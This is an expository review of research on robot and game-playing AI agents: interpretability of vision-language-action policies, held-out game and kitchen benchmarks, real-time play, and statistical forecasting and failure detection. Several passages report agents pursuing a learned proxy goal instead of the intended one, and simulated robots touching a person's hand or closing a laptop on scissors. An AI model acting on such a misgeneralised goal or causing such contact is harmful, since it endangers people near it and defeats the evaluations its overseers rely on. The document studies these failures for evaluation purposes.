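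In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) began with the robot's behaviour instead of words. Their software identified key moments in each run by finding the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, closely reproduce the gripper's path. It then grouped similar moments into events, such as grasping or releasing an object. They trained sparse autoencoders on the policy's activations and ranked the features by how sharply they changed at these events.

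They then switched off one feature at a time. In OpenVLA's last layer, switching off a feature that changed at events reduced average success from 68.0% to 48.8%. Switching off one that was simply very active around events reduced it only to 63.8%, and switching off a random one had no real effect. In π0.5, switching off any one feature in the vision-language part lowered success by less than three percentage points, while switching off a highly ranked feature in the action expert usually reduced it to almost zero.

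A gentler edit was more useful. Jin and colleagues amplified six features in each of two tasks that involve lifting a bowl. In each task, amplifying one of the features to 1.5 times its normal strength made π0.5 lift the bowl higher, by an average of 6.1 centimetres in one task and 7.2 in the other. The robot still completed the task in all 50 of these trials. One of the two features was found without the ranking, among those selected at random.

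### Why a feature need not be a concept

The experiments don't justify calling these the "lift" features. A feature might represent the idea of lifting an object, or it might only add an upward push at a certain stage of a familiar movement. Each group of tasks had its own autoencoder, so the results don't show whether any single feature raises the bowl in both tasks. In OpenVLA and π0.5's action expert, switching off features chosen for their role in certain tasks harmed other tasks about as much. The researchers suggest that many of these features contribute to movements the tasks share, and say that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

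The same caution applies to features that a probe can read. Suppose a household robot has only found cups on the left-hand shelf. A probe labelled "cup" may be detecting the left-hand shelf, and an edit that makes the robot fetch a cup may only send its arm to the left. To tell whether the robot's internal state represents the cup or its usual place, researchers would have to move the cup to the right. If the state represents the cup, the probe should give the new position and the same edit should send the arm there. Lu, Li and colleagues didn't separate objects from their usual places in this way.

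Sparse autoencoders can also miss information that the policy needs. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations at layer 16 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which captured 99.9% of their variation, the robot failed every task. OpenVLA chooses among 256 possible values for each part of a movement, so a small error can make it choose the wrong value, and errors then build up as the arm moves. A reconstruction that captures almost all the variation in a network's activations can therefore be useless for predicting what the robot does.

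### Policies that follow a moved object

Some policies newer than OpenVLA and π0.5 cope much better with displacement. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) built a policy with only 0.21 billion weights. They cut LIBERO's demonstrations into stages, such as approaching and grasping, and recorded the gripper's path in each stage relative to the object involved. They could then put the object almost anywhere within reach, move the path along with it, and keep the new demonstration if it succeeded in simulation. This gave them over 132,000 demonstrations in which an object's identity no longer revealed its position.

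They also gave the policy a separate vision system that supplies a list of objects and their coordinates. In one group of LIBERO tasks, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of attempts after they moved the target 28 centimetres. To check that RageVLA used the list, they shuffled the coordinates but left the camera images unchanged, and success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%.

The list has some of the properties of a belief. It tracks where objects are, the policy acts on it, and changing it changes what the robot does. But the vision system produces it from the current images, so it doesn't keep track of a cup hidden behind a closed cupboard door. RageVLA is also less general than π0.5, because its vision system learned to recognise LIBERO's objects from labels that the simulator supplied. RageVLA succeeded only about half the time when LIBERO-PRO changed the task itself.

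Size does not seem to limit RageVLA. A version with an action generator about three times as large scored 0.73 overall on LIBERO-PRO, up from 0.72. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes another policy, which expresses movements relative to what it currently observes instead of in fixed coordinates. That policy scored 82.1% when the layout of objects changed in LIBERO-Plus, a different robustness test.

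*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5 scores 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus as a whole. This is compatible with its failures on LIBERO-PRO, because the overall score covers seven kinds of change, including lighting, camera position and wording, and only one of them is the layout of objects. LIBERO-PRO's position test makes objects swap places, so an arm that goes to the old position reaches the wrong object.

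### Is there a conflict with the world-model theorem?

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that does well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals must encode a model of its environment. Policies that reach for objects that are no longer there do not contradict this theorem, because it applies only to competent agents and these policies are not competent in the required sense. Moving the soup 20 centimetres to the left produces another state of the same environment, so a generally capable agent would have to cope with it.

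LIBERO-PRO's results roughly show how far the policies fall short. In the tasks that vary mainly in their objects, RageVLA succeeded 94% of the time after objects had changed places, so the best possible policy must do at least that well. None of the earlier models in Singh and Kanjilal's comparison, including π0.5, succeeded more than 20% of the time. The theorem's failure rate δ for these models is therefore at least 1 − 0.20/0.94, or about 0.79. Cifuentes's version of the theorem, which covers agents that act partly at random, as π0.5 does, requires δ to be below 0.5. For a policy that never succeeds, δ is 1, and even the original theorem implies nothing about what the policy encodes.

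The policies also do poorly on the sequences of goals that the theorem depends on. Zhou and colleagues describe a policy that could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given both tasks in one instruction.

The theorem and the robot experiments are compatible, because the theorem does not imply that an incompetent policy has no world model. OpenVLA may well have a partial one that works in familiar scenes, as the probes of Molinari and colleagues suggest. If robot policies become competent at long and varied tasks, the theorem implies that their behaviour will reveal more accurate information about the effects of their actions. Engineers may speed this up by explicitly building in a world model. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) found that doing so brought clear gains over policies that learn only actions, especially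 in long tasks and changing scenes, although no single way of representing the world worked best everywhere.

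## Performance tests in environments held out from training

The robot arms that reached for an object's old position were working at a familiar table. Whole games and kitchens held out of training are a harder test. Generalist agents can now do a lot in them, but their scores depend heavily on which controls they use and whether the environment pauses while they decide.

### First attempts at new games

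In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team kept two survival games, Minecraft and the Viking village-building game ASKA, out of both the recorded play and the reinforcement learning. In Minecraft, the team set 50 kinds of task, such as harvesting coal or fighting a zombie, with 15 starting configurations each. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 kinds, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed tasks of only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

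SIMA 2 had not been trained to play Minecraft, but the Gemini model inside it had learned about the game from the web. The team chose Minecraft partly to test whether SIMA 2 could use that knowledge. ASKA went on sale only in June 2024, so Gemini probably knew much less about it.

To judge how hard the tasks were, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. Given written instructions on the controls and basic rules, they succeeded on about 19% of a subset of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of a subset of 25 ASKA tasks. The team counted only first attempts, because people learned the rules and the layout within two or three tasks and were no longer beginners.

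The SIMA Team suggests that SIMA 2's first attempts are approaching those of a human newcomer, but warns against reading too much into a direct comparison. People more often failed because they ran out of time, while agents failed because they explored badly. A longer time limit would therefore probably help people more than it would help SIMA 2, and could change which scored better.

The team also tried SIMA 2 in The Gunk, a story-driven game about cleaning up a planet with a suction tool. With a person giving instructions, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes. It inferred from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it had to hold down a mouse button. The demonstration has no success rate, but it shows SIMA 2 using a tool that was not in any of its training games.

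ByteDance Seed tested *Game-TARS* in four unseen browser games, where it beat human newcomers at a jumping game and a flying game. The games paused while it chose each action, and the reported score was the best of at least five runs. Reporting the best run favours inconsistent players, since an agent that plays well one time in five has a 67% chance of playing well at least once in five runs. The human score was also the best of at least four people, so the comparison is between peak performances. Game-TARS also completed 72% of exploration and object-handling tasks in Minecraft, but it had trained on Minecraft, so that figure measures performance on new tasks in a familiar environment.

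An agent's score in one new game only weakly predicts its score in another. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) compares commercial models with GameScaling-9B, a policy trained on 1,600 hours of human play, in five games that none of them had trained on.

| Model | Obstacle Run3D | Last Stand | Monster Shoot | Scene Escape | Cue Chase | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
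| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| GameScaling-9B | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

GameScaling-9B has the best score in Monster Shoot and the worst in Last Stand. Its Monster Shoot score is uncertain, with a range from 0.30 to 1.00. Claude Opus 4.7 did twice as well as the previous version in Last Stand and less than half as well in Cue Chase. Because there are only five games, replacing one could reorder the whole table.

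In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample. They held out 50 browser games with 287 tasks and trained a model with 9 billion weights on 518 other games. Its average progress rose from 14.3% to 31.2% in the held-out games, and from 30.0% to 53.1% on a benchmark of 34 games that other researchers had built. Progress measures the furthest point the agent reached in each task, not the share of tasks it finished. These games also paused while the model decided what to do.

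### New kitchens and new jobs

Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa365*, built a simulator with 2,500 kitchens for training and another ten for testing. They trained four robot policies on 300 tasks, with 100 human demonstrations of each. Some tasks need one skill, such as opening a drawer, and others need a sequence of two to fifteen steps.

In the training kitchens, the best policy, GR00T N1.5, succeeded in 43.0% of attempts at single skills, 9.6% of attempts at sequences it had trained on and 4.4% of attempts at new sequences. π0.5 scored 39.6%, 7.1% and 1.2%. Length reduced success more than novelty did. If each skill works 43% of the time and failures are independent, a robot will complete two skills in a row 18% of the time and three in a row 8%.

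Nasiriany and colleagues then moved GR00T N1.5 to the ten new kitchens. The table gives its success rates there with different training.

| Training before the test in new kitchens | Single skills | Sequences in the original training | Sequences not in the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kitchens only | 41.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 500 demonstrations per task in the new kitchens only | 60.6% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
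| Both | 68.5% | 40.6% | 42.1% |

In the new kitchens, the policy performed single skills almost as well as before but did much worse on sequences. The new kitchens may not be the only reason, because the researchers also added 1,615 hours of computer-generated demonstrations to the original training for this experiment. These were all of single skills and may have made the policy worse at longer tasks. In a separate test with 50 demonstrations per task in the new kitchens, the policy completed 32.3% of the sequences missing from its original training when that training used only human demonstrations and 22.7% when it also included generated ones.

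The bottom row is the most encouraging for developers and the easiest to misread. The 42.1% score on "unseen" sequences came after 500 demonstrations of each one, so it measures how well earlier training prepares a robot to learn a new job. With that training, the robot needed about a third as many new demonstrations.

### What carries over

A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues describe, provides the most systematic evidence on game agents. It compared 120 training configurations, varying the amount of training data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model. More data improved play in the training worlds. More variety improved play in related worlds but helped little in distant ones.

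The gains that appeared in nearly all worlds came early in training, apparently while the models were learning to use the controls. Knowing that the mouse turns the camera helps an agent in most three-dimensional games, whereas knowing which enemy drops a key rarely helps outside the game where it was learned.

NitroGen shows the same pattern within a single game. Magne and colleagues trained it on all their data except one game, then trained it further on that game and compared it with an identical network trained only on that game. With 30 hours of data from a 3D action role-playing game, the earlier training raised success by 52% in combat, 25% in navigation and 5% in tasks that depended on the game's own rules. These gains are relative, so if the network without earlier training completed 40% of the combat tasks, NitroGen would complete about 61%.

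In a second held-out game, a dungeon game seen from above at an angle, the average gain was 10%, compared with 25% for the role-playing game. Magne and colleagues note that action role-playing games made up about 35% of the hours in NitroGen's training videos, while games like the second one were less common. They tested no other held-out games. Both results came after further training, so the 52% does not measure how well NitroGen plays a game it has never encountered.

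Earlier training can matter a great deal even if its effect is barely visible at first. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) studied a learned simulator that predicts the next frame of simple puzzle games. They identified 69 recurring rules across 20 games, such as a tile that rotates whatever lands on it. They scored the simulator only on the cells that each rule changed, because copying the previous frame gets 98.8% of all cells right.

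| Simulator | Accuracy before a rule's first occurrence | Accuracy over all occurrences | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on other games, then fixed | 1.8% | 18.4% | 14.5% |
| No earlier training, learns during play | 3.9% | 35.0% | 48.8% |
| Trained on other games, learns during play | 3.7% | 69.1% | 81.2% |

Training on other games gave the simulator no advantage on a rule that had not yet occurred in the new game. Once the simulator could keep adjusting its weights in the new game, the same training nearly doubled its accuracy. Half of the rules took up to about 80 occurrences to learn, with a rule counted as learned if accuracy reached 80% and stayed there. When Onoda and colleagues withheld the moments when a particular rule operated, the simulator hardly improved on that rule, so it was learning individual rules and not just getting used to the look of the game.

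Two systems that both score low on a first attempt can still learn at very different speeds. The SIMA Team found that SIMA 2 could improve in ASKA without human demonstrations. Gemini graded videos of SIMA 2's attempts out of 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the graded attempts. After several rounds, its scores on a fixed set of tasks all passed 50, the threshold for success, and some exceeded those of human players. Because SIMA 2 had now trained in ASKA, the game no longer counted as held out.

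Practice can also help with tasks that a robot hasn't practised. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, let general robot policies practise many tasks at once and then tested them on others. They compared three ways of using the experience. The simplest trains the policy to copy its own successful attempts. Another leaves the policy alone and trains a critic, a network Q that estimates how much reward an action will lead to. In situation s, with task c, the policy proposes N actions and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate:

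i* = argmax_i Q(s, a_i, c).

The third method trains the policy itself to produce actions that the critic rates highly.

All three methods somewhat improved performance on unseen tasks when the practice tasks were varied enough, but the methods with a critic did much better, and training the policy against the critic worked best. This is probably because a critic also learns from failures, which are discarded when the policy only copies successes. Both the number of practice tasks and whether they required different ways of moving mattered. Korniak and colleagues don't expect this to work for arbitrary tasks, because the new tasks have to be related to the practice tasks.

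Nasiriany and colleagues also found that more varied training helped. They gave each policy 50 demonstrations per task in the new kitchens and tested it on the sequences missing from the original training. The success rate was 11.2% for a policy with no earlier training, 23.8% after earlier training on 50 tasks, and 32.3% after earlier training on 300.

Further training can also erase skills. When Nasiriany and colleagues trained a policy on progressively longer tasks, its success rate on single skills fell from 41.5% to 13.9% after the second stage and 10.6% after the fourth. A test result applies only to the weights that were tested, so it may not hold after the developers' next update.

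### When the game doesn't wait

A game that pauses for the agent tests whether the agent can find a good action, but not whether it can find one in time. Luo and colleagues use four public game benchmarks to compare GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose language model, with a game-playing policy with 8 billion weights from a project called Gamer.

| Model | Average score when the game pauses | Average score when it keeps running |
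|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 17.6 |
| Gamer's 8-billion-weight policy | 33.9 | 29.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol lost 34.5 points and the smaller policy lost 4.4, which reversed their ranking. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer language model, had the same problem on RealtimeBench, a set of 60 held-out tasks in six types of game. It took about 19 seconds to respond. When the games paused, it beat a faster model in five of the six types. When they kept running, it averaged 1.51 out of 100, while the faster model averaged 13.51.

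A slow model may still understand a new game. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games in which nothing moves until the player acts. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It expressed each game's mechanics as logical rules and developed a shorthand for keeping track of the game and planning moves.

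These games are much like those in Onoda and colleagues' experiments, where a simulator with 35 million weights had to see a rule operate many times to learn it. That simulator takes in only the last three frames, so it can remember a rule only by changing its weights. GPT-6 Astra can reason about a rule in words or symbols and apply it immediately. This kind of learning is also more useful to an observer, who can check a written rule against the game.

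Reasoning takes time and doesn't always help. ByteDance Seed compared versions of Game-TARS that reasoned at every step, at no step or only at selected steps. In the number puzzle 2048, reasoning at every step raised the score from 445 to 986. In the shooting game Doom, it lowered the score from 13.2 to 7.2, partly because of the delay and partly because the model sometimes wrongly concluded that it had already reached its goal and stopped acting. Reasoning only at selected steps came close to the better score in each game, with 924 in 2048 and 11.5 in Doom.

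A different interface can also work around the delay. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a spaceship game in which a model that chose one action per call kept losing because each action arrived after the ship had been destroyed. Their system lets the model write a small program that keeps playing on its own until some event triggers another call to the model. After three losses, one of these programs took over and won, 86 seconds into the session. Such a program is also easier to predict than a network because anyone can read the conditions under which it will fire or turn.

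In Minecraft, the controls matter a lot even without a time limit of seconds. SIMA 2 had to play from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, and it failed at 24 of the 50 kinds of task. Luo and colleagues describe four agents running Gemini 4 Argon that controlled their characters through a software library, using ready-made commands instead of key presses. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in about 27 hours on Easy difficulty. The dragon run used a newer model and happened only once, so the difference can't be attributed to the interface alone. A controlled study of NetHack, another complex game, isolated the effect of the interface. Giving a model a library of ready-made skills nearly tripled its progress without any training and cut the computing cost per game by 86%.

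### Language models controlling robots

In its December 2025 paper, the SIMA Team also tested Gemini models that were not trained on game controls. Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks and the larger Pro model in 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. The tasks came from the ten environments SIMA 2 had trained in, so this was not a held-out test for SIMA 2. The team concluded that competent control doesn't emerge from training on text and images and has to be taught.

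The SIMA Team's game scores can't be compared directly with scores from a robot test by Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm. In the test, language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in ten household and industrial tasks. The body, controls and tasks differ from those in the games, and each model has practice episodes first.

How much a robot's test score reflects the language model's ability depends on what other systems help control the robot. In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models with different robots and kinds of control. On a good run, a general-purpose model with no robotics training could steer a four-legged robot slowly through a maze while a separate controller moved the legs. Models that directly chose each movement of a robot arm's gripper completed between 0 and 5.5% of tasks. They did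 far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model that handled the movements, but the pair usually did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, because the language model sometimes overrode good actions. With the best supervisors, this loss was small, and results improved on tasks that the vision-language-action model couldn't do alone.

Berman and colleagues also used the Unitree G1. No model made it stand up from a collapsed position, whether by commanding its joints, writing a control program or training a controller. Some models wrote programs that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. Commanding the joints directly would not have worked in real time, because balancing requires about 83 commands a second and the models issued one every two and a half to five seconds. The researchers paused the simulator between commands to test what the models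 could do when speed didn't matter.

In a pendulum task and a pinball-like game that the researchers invented for the study, older and newer models did about equally well at the first attempt, except that Claude Mythos Preview's first attempts with the pendulum were often better. Most of the newer models' advantage appeared in later attempts, after they had seen what went wrong. A test that allows practice may therefore rank the models differently from one that scores only first attempts, so anyone using the result needs to know whether the robot will be able to practise.

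### Why a high score doesn't identify the goal

At best, a held-out test gives a fair estimate of how often an agent would succeed at similar tasks. Suppose a robot succeeds in 60 of 100 independent episodes, spread over ten tasks. Its long-run success rate on those tasks is probably between 50 and 70%. The result gives much less information about an eleventh task, because the sample contains only ten tasks.

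An average can also hide changes that matter. Berman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had similar overall scores at steering a four-legged robot through eleven navigation tasks. But the newer model scored 24 points higher at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, while its score for finding a way round invisible walls, which would matter for a robot used among glass doors, fell from 15% to 3%.

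A model can score zero because a task is impossible, so even zeros need checking. Luo and colleagues describe a model that learned from two or three browser games and then succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts at the first task in one new game and 24 of 30 in another. On the second task, it and every rival model scored zero. No player could have reached the target in the 100 steps allowed, so those scores don't measure what the models had learned.

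None of these scores shows which goal the agent was pursuing. The SIMA Team's software detects success in ASKA mainly from words that appear on the screen, so any behaviour that produces the right words counts. In some tests, the team requires the words to stay on the screen for several seconds or allows only a few actions after the task is done. These rules exclude an agent that reaches the right result by accident and carries on, so success under them is some evidence that the agent recognises when it has finished. But success doesn't show whether the agent gathered wood because it was instructed to or because it gathers wood in every survival game.

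The mouse that learned to run to the top right corner shows how badly a held-out score can mislead. Every maze it met had a new layout, so its developers could have tested it in a thousand unseen mazes with the cheese still in that corner. It would have scored almost as well as a mouse that had learned to seek the cheese, because the new layouts would have tested its navigation but not its goal.

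Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't solve this. Testing a robot in a hundred new kitchens with blue cups would give a good estimate of how often it can fetch a blue cup. But a test in one new kitchen with a white cup and a blue jug would reveal more about what the robot was trying to fetch, provided the tester recorded what it picked up and not only whether it succeeded.

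## Statistical forecasts of where an agent will succeed or fail

A robot that fetched the cup in 90 of 100 new kitchens may still be likely to fail in the next one if that kitchen is dark and the cup is behind a jug. An average success rate gives the same forecast for every new case. Researchers have several ways to forecast a particular case using features of the task, the scene or the agent's activations, without needing a theory of what the agent wants.

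### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) forecast whether a language model will answer a given question correctly. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more". For example, a question that asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moved it while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

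A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. To find it, the researchers take only questions on which no other demand is higher, and fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level. In its simplest form, the curve depends only on the gap between the model's ability a and the question's demand d:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d))),

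where k sets how steep the curve is. If k is 2 and the question is one level above the model's ability, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%. One level below, it is 88%.

Unlike an average score, an ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of the questions that mainly tested natural science, and its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

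Comparing abilities with demands can also explain results that look contradictory. In the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe a small DeepSeek model that scored 90.5% on one test of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another. Its quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical question in the first test demanded levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, while questions in the second demanded around level 4 and sometimes 5.

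The researchers made their actual forecasts with a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, rather than with the simple curve. They trained it on each model's past results, and its inputs were a question's 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a language model that they had trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a second random forest that used only a numerical summary of the words.

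The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen success a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5. The figures are averages over 15 language models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

| Forecaster | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
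| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels ranked questions no better than the trained language model did, but they were better calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities were closer to actual success rates. The average mismatch was about 1 percentage point for the demand levels and 4 for the language model, rising to 4 and 12 on new benchmarks. The word summary did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, so whatever it had learned was specific to the old ones.

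The forecasts got worse on new benchmarks mainly for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues blame their question set, which misses some combinations of demands and has too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. The shortage of hard questions has probably grown, because today's models are far stronger than o1.

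Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, reports that the method predicts success on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The closest figures in the paper are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks. If the 88% comes from these figures, it measures how reliably the method ranks successes above failures on familiar tasks, not the share of correct predictions on new ones.

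*Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, which makes evaluation cheaper. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, which shares an author with *Scales++*, looks forward to adding scales for propensities. The present scales measure only what a model can do, so they can't distinguish a model that is unable to do a task from one that tends to do something else instead.

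### Choosing which robot trials to run

These scales cover only text, so they leave out physical details that a robot's success depends on. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) forecast a robot's performance from the layout of the scene. They fine-tuned π0 on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the height of the table and the position of a camera. They did not vary the lighting or the wording of the instruction, as other robot tests do.

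They first ran the robot in every combination it could reach. This took 2,331 trials of about a minute each, scored by how far the robot got. They then used the results to simulate a tester who has time for only 100 of the 700 to 800 trials per task and must predict the rest.

The tester starts with 30 random trials and fits a statistical model to the results. One of the models they tried, a Gaussian process, predicts the score for an untested combination x from the scores of similar combinations x′. It measures similarity as

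k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−Σ (x_i − x′_i)² / ℓ_i²),

where σ² reflects how much scores vary overall, and ℓ_i is roughly how far factor i can change before one result says little about another. The method estimates each ℓ_i from the trials. If table height hardly matters, its ℓ_i comes out large, and a trial at one height counts as evidence about the others. The model also reports how uncertain each prediction is. The tester runs whichever trial should be most informative, refits the model and repeats.

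The best variant replaced the Gaussian process with four small neural networks and favoured trials on which their predictions differed. Choosing informative trials typically took 60 to 80 trials to match the accuracy of 100 random ones. Random testing was still competitive, and the error levelled off above zero with either approach, perhaps because the robot and the human scorers weren't perfectly consistent.

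Liao and colleagues also report accurate predictions outside the robot's training conditions. The robot's demonstrations covered two quarters of the table, two of the three heights and two of the three camera positions. But the tester's 100 trials came from the whole range, so the forecaster had data from conditions that were new to the robot. The results don't show how well the method would predict the effect of a factor the tester never varied, such as lighting.

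### When separate effects don't add up

Changing one thing at a time and adding up the effects saves time, but the total can be wrong. The invented figures below illustrate how this can happen.

| Scene (invented figures) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Blue cup, bright light | 90% |
| White cup, bright light | 80% |
| Blue cup, dim light | 75% |
| White cup, dim light, predicted by adding the two losses | 65% |
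| White cup, dim light, actual | 15% |

Suppose this robot can find a cup by its colour or by its outline. A white cup removes the colour clue, and dim light removes the outline. The robot can still find the cup after either change alone, but not after both. Statisticians call this an interaction, and testing one factor at a time will not reveal it.

Liao and colleagues found that combined changes had roughly additive effects on their robot, but their data include a large exception. In the task with the pot, on the left half of the table, the robot averaged 4.06 points out of 6 with the table high and the camera at the back. Lowering the table reduced the score to 3.43, and moving the camera to the right reduced it to 3.83. If these losses were additive, making both changes would give a score of 3.20. The actual score was 1.00, even though each height and each camera position had appeared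 in the robot's training. A Gaussian process can represent this kind of interaction, but it needs data from that part of the range.

### Running the policy inside a generated video

Factor-based testing still needs a real robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) replaces the robot's surroundings with generated video. The team further trained Veo, Google DeepMind's video generator, on recordings of robots to generate what a robot's four cameras would show, given a starting image and a series of robot poses. The policy receives the generated images as if they were real and chooses its next movements, which determine the next stretch of video. A person then watches the eight-second video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

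The team checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials with a two-armed robot. In familiar scenes, they compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were lower.

To create unfamiliar scenes, the team used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object that the robot had to handle to a photograph of the table. They then built the same scenes with real objects. For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would harm its performance least, the cloth more and the new object most. The real trials produced the same order.

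To measure ranking errors, the team took, for each condition, the largest gap in real success rate between it and any condition that the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it. These gaps averaged 6 percentage points, so the simulator confused only conditions with similar real success rates. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.86, which is high, but it comes from a handful of conditions, and one different result could change it a lot.

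The team also compared five policies under each kind of change. Predictions were good for cloths and toys. Every policy did badly with new objects, which made it harder to tell them apart. The simulated success rates were again too low. A developer can still use them to choose between two policies, but someone deciding whether a policy is reliable enough for a kitchen needs the actual rate. A few real trials could supply a correction, though one measured in familiar scenes might not apply to unfamiliar ones.

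A video also shows how the robot fails. When the team told it to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, and in many of its other failures with new objects it also reached for something more familiar. This is more like the robot that delivered a blue jug than one that drops the cup.

The method may be most useful for testing dangerous situations, because a simulated accident can't hurt anyone. In one simulated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. The team saw the same behaviour when they recreated these scenes with real props. They present these as examples and don't report how many of the simulator's other warnings would have proved false.

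Some false warnings seem likely because Veo makes mistakes of its own. It has trouble depicting contact between objects, especially small ones, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Most household chores also take much longer than eight seconds.

### Warnings during the run

A forecast can also start after the robot does. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that reads a policy's activations as it works and warns when the attempt is likely to fail. It is a small network that takes the activations e_t from the policy's last layer at each step t. In one version, a function g turns them into a number, σ squeezes that number to between 0 and 1, and the detector adds up the results:

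s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

The researchers trained the detector on successful and failed attempts at several tasks. They labelled each attempt only by its outcome, without marking when things went wrong. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

They tested it on tasks that it had not trained on. In simulation, with OpenVLA and versions of π0, its average AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.81 on familiar tasks. The best alternative, which compared the activations with stored examples of success and failure, scored 0.74 on unseen tasks. The policies' own confidence in their actions predicted outcomes poorly, scoring 0.54 to 0.62. Failed attempts in one simulator always ran to the time limit, so a detector could have raised its score just by tracking elapsed time. The researchers prevented this by cutting all attempts at a task to the same length before scoring.

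On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, no method scored above 0.64 on unseen tasks. The researchers suggest that these tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. In some of the simulated tests, the activations from failing attempts had drifted into the same region regardless of the task, but on the real arm, the activations from successes and failures overlapped.

The detector also needs a threshold for raising the alarm, which the researchers set by conformal prediction. This method uses the scores of past successful attempts to find a threshold that only a chosen share of them would cross. If that share is 10%, at most about 10% of future successes should trigger a false alarm. This guarantee assumes that future attempts resemble past ones. On unseen tasks, the false alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit in three of the five sets of tests.

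The researchers mostly describe failures of competence, such as missed grasps, slipping objects and frozen arms. They did not test whether the detector would flag a robot that smoothly delivers the wrong object. The activations in that case might look much like those of a success.

### Scoring the forecasts

AUROC measures only whether a forecaster puts cases in the right order. If it halved all its probabilities, its AUROC would stay the same. The Brier score also penalises probabilities that are too high or too low. It is the average of

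(p − o)²,

where p is the predicted probability of success and o is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower is better.

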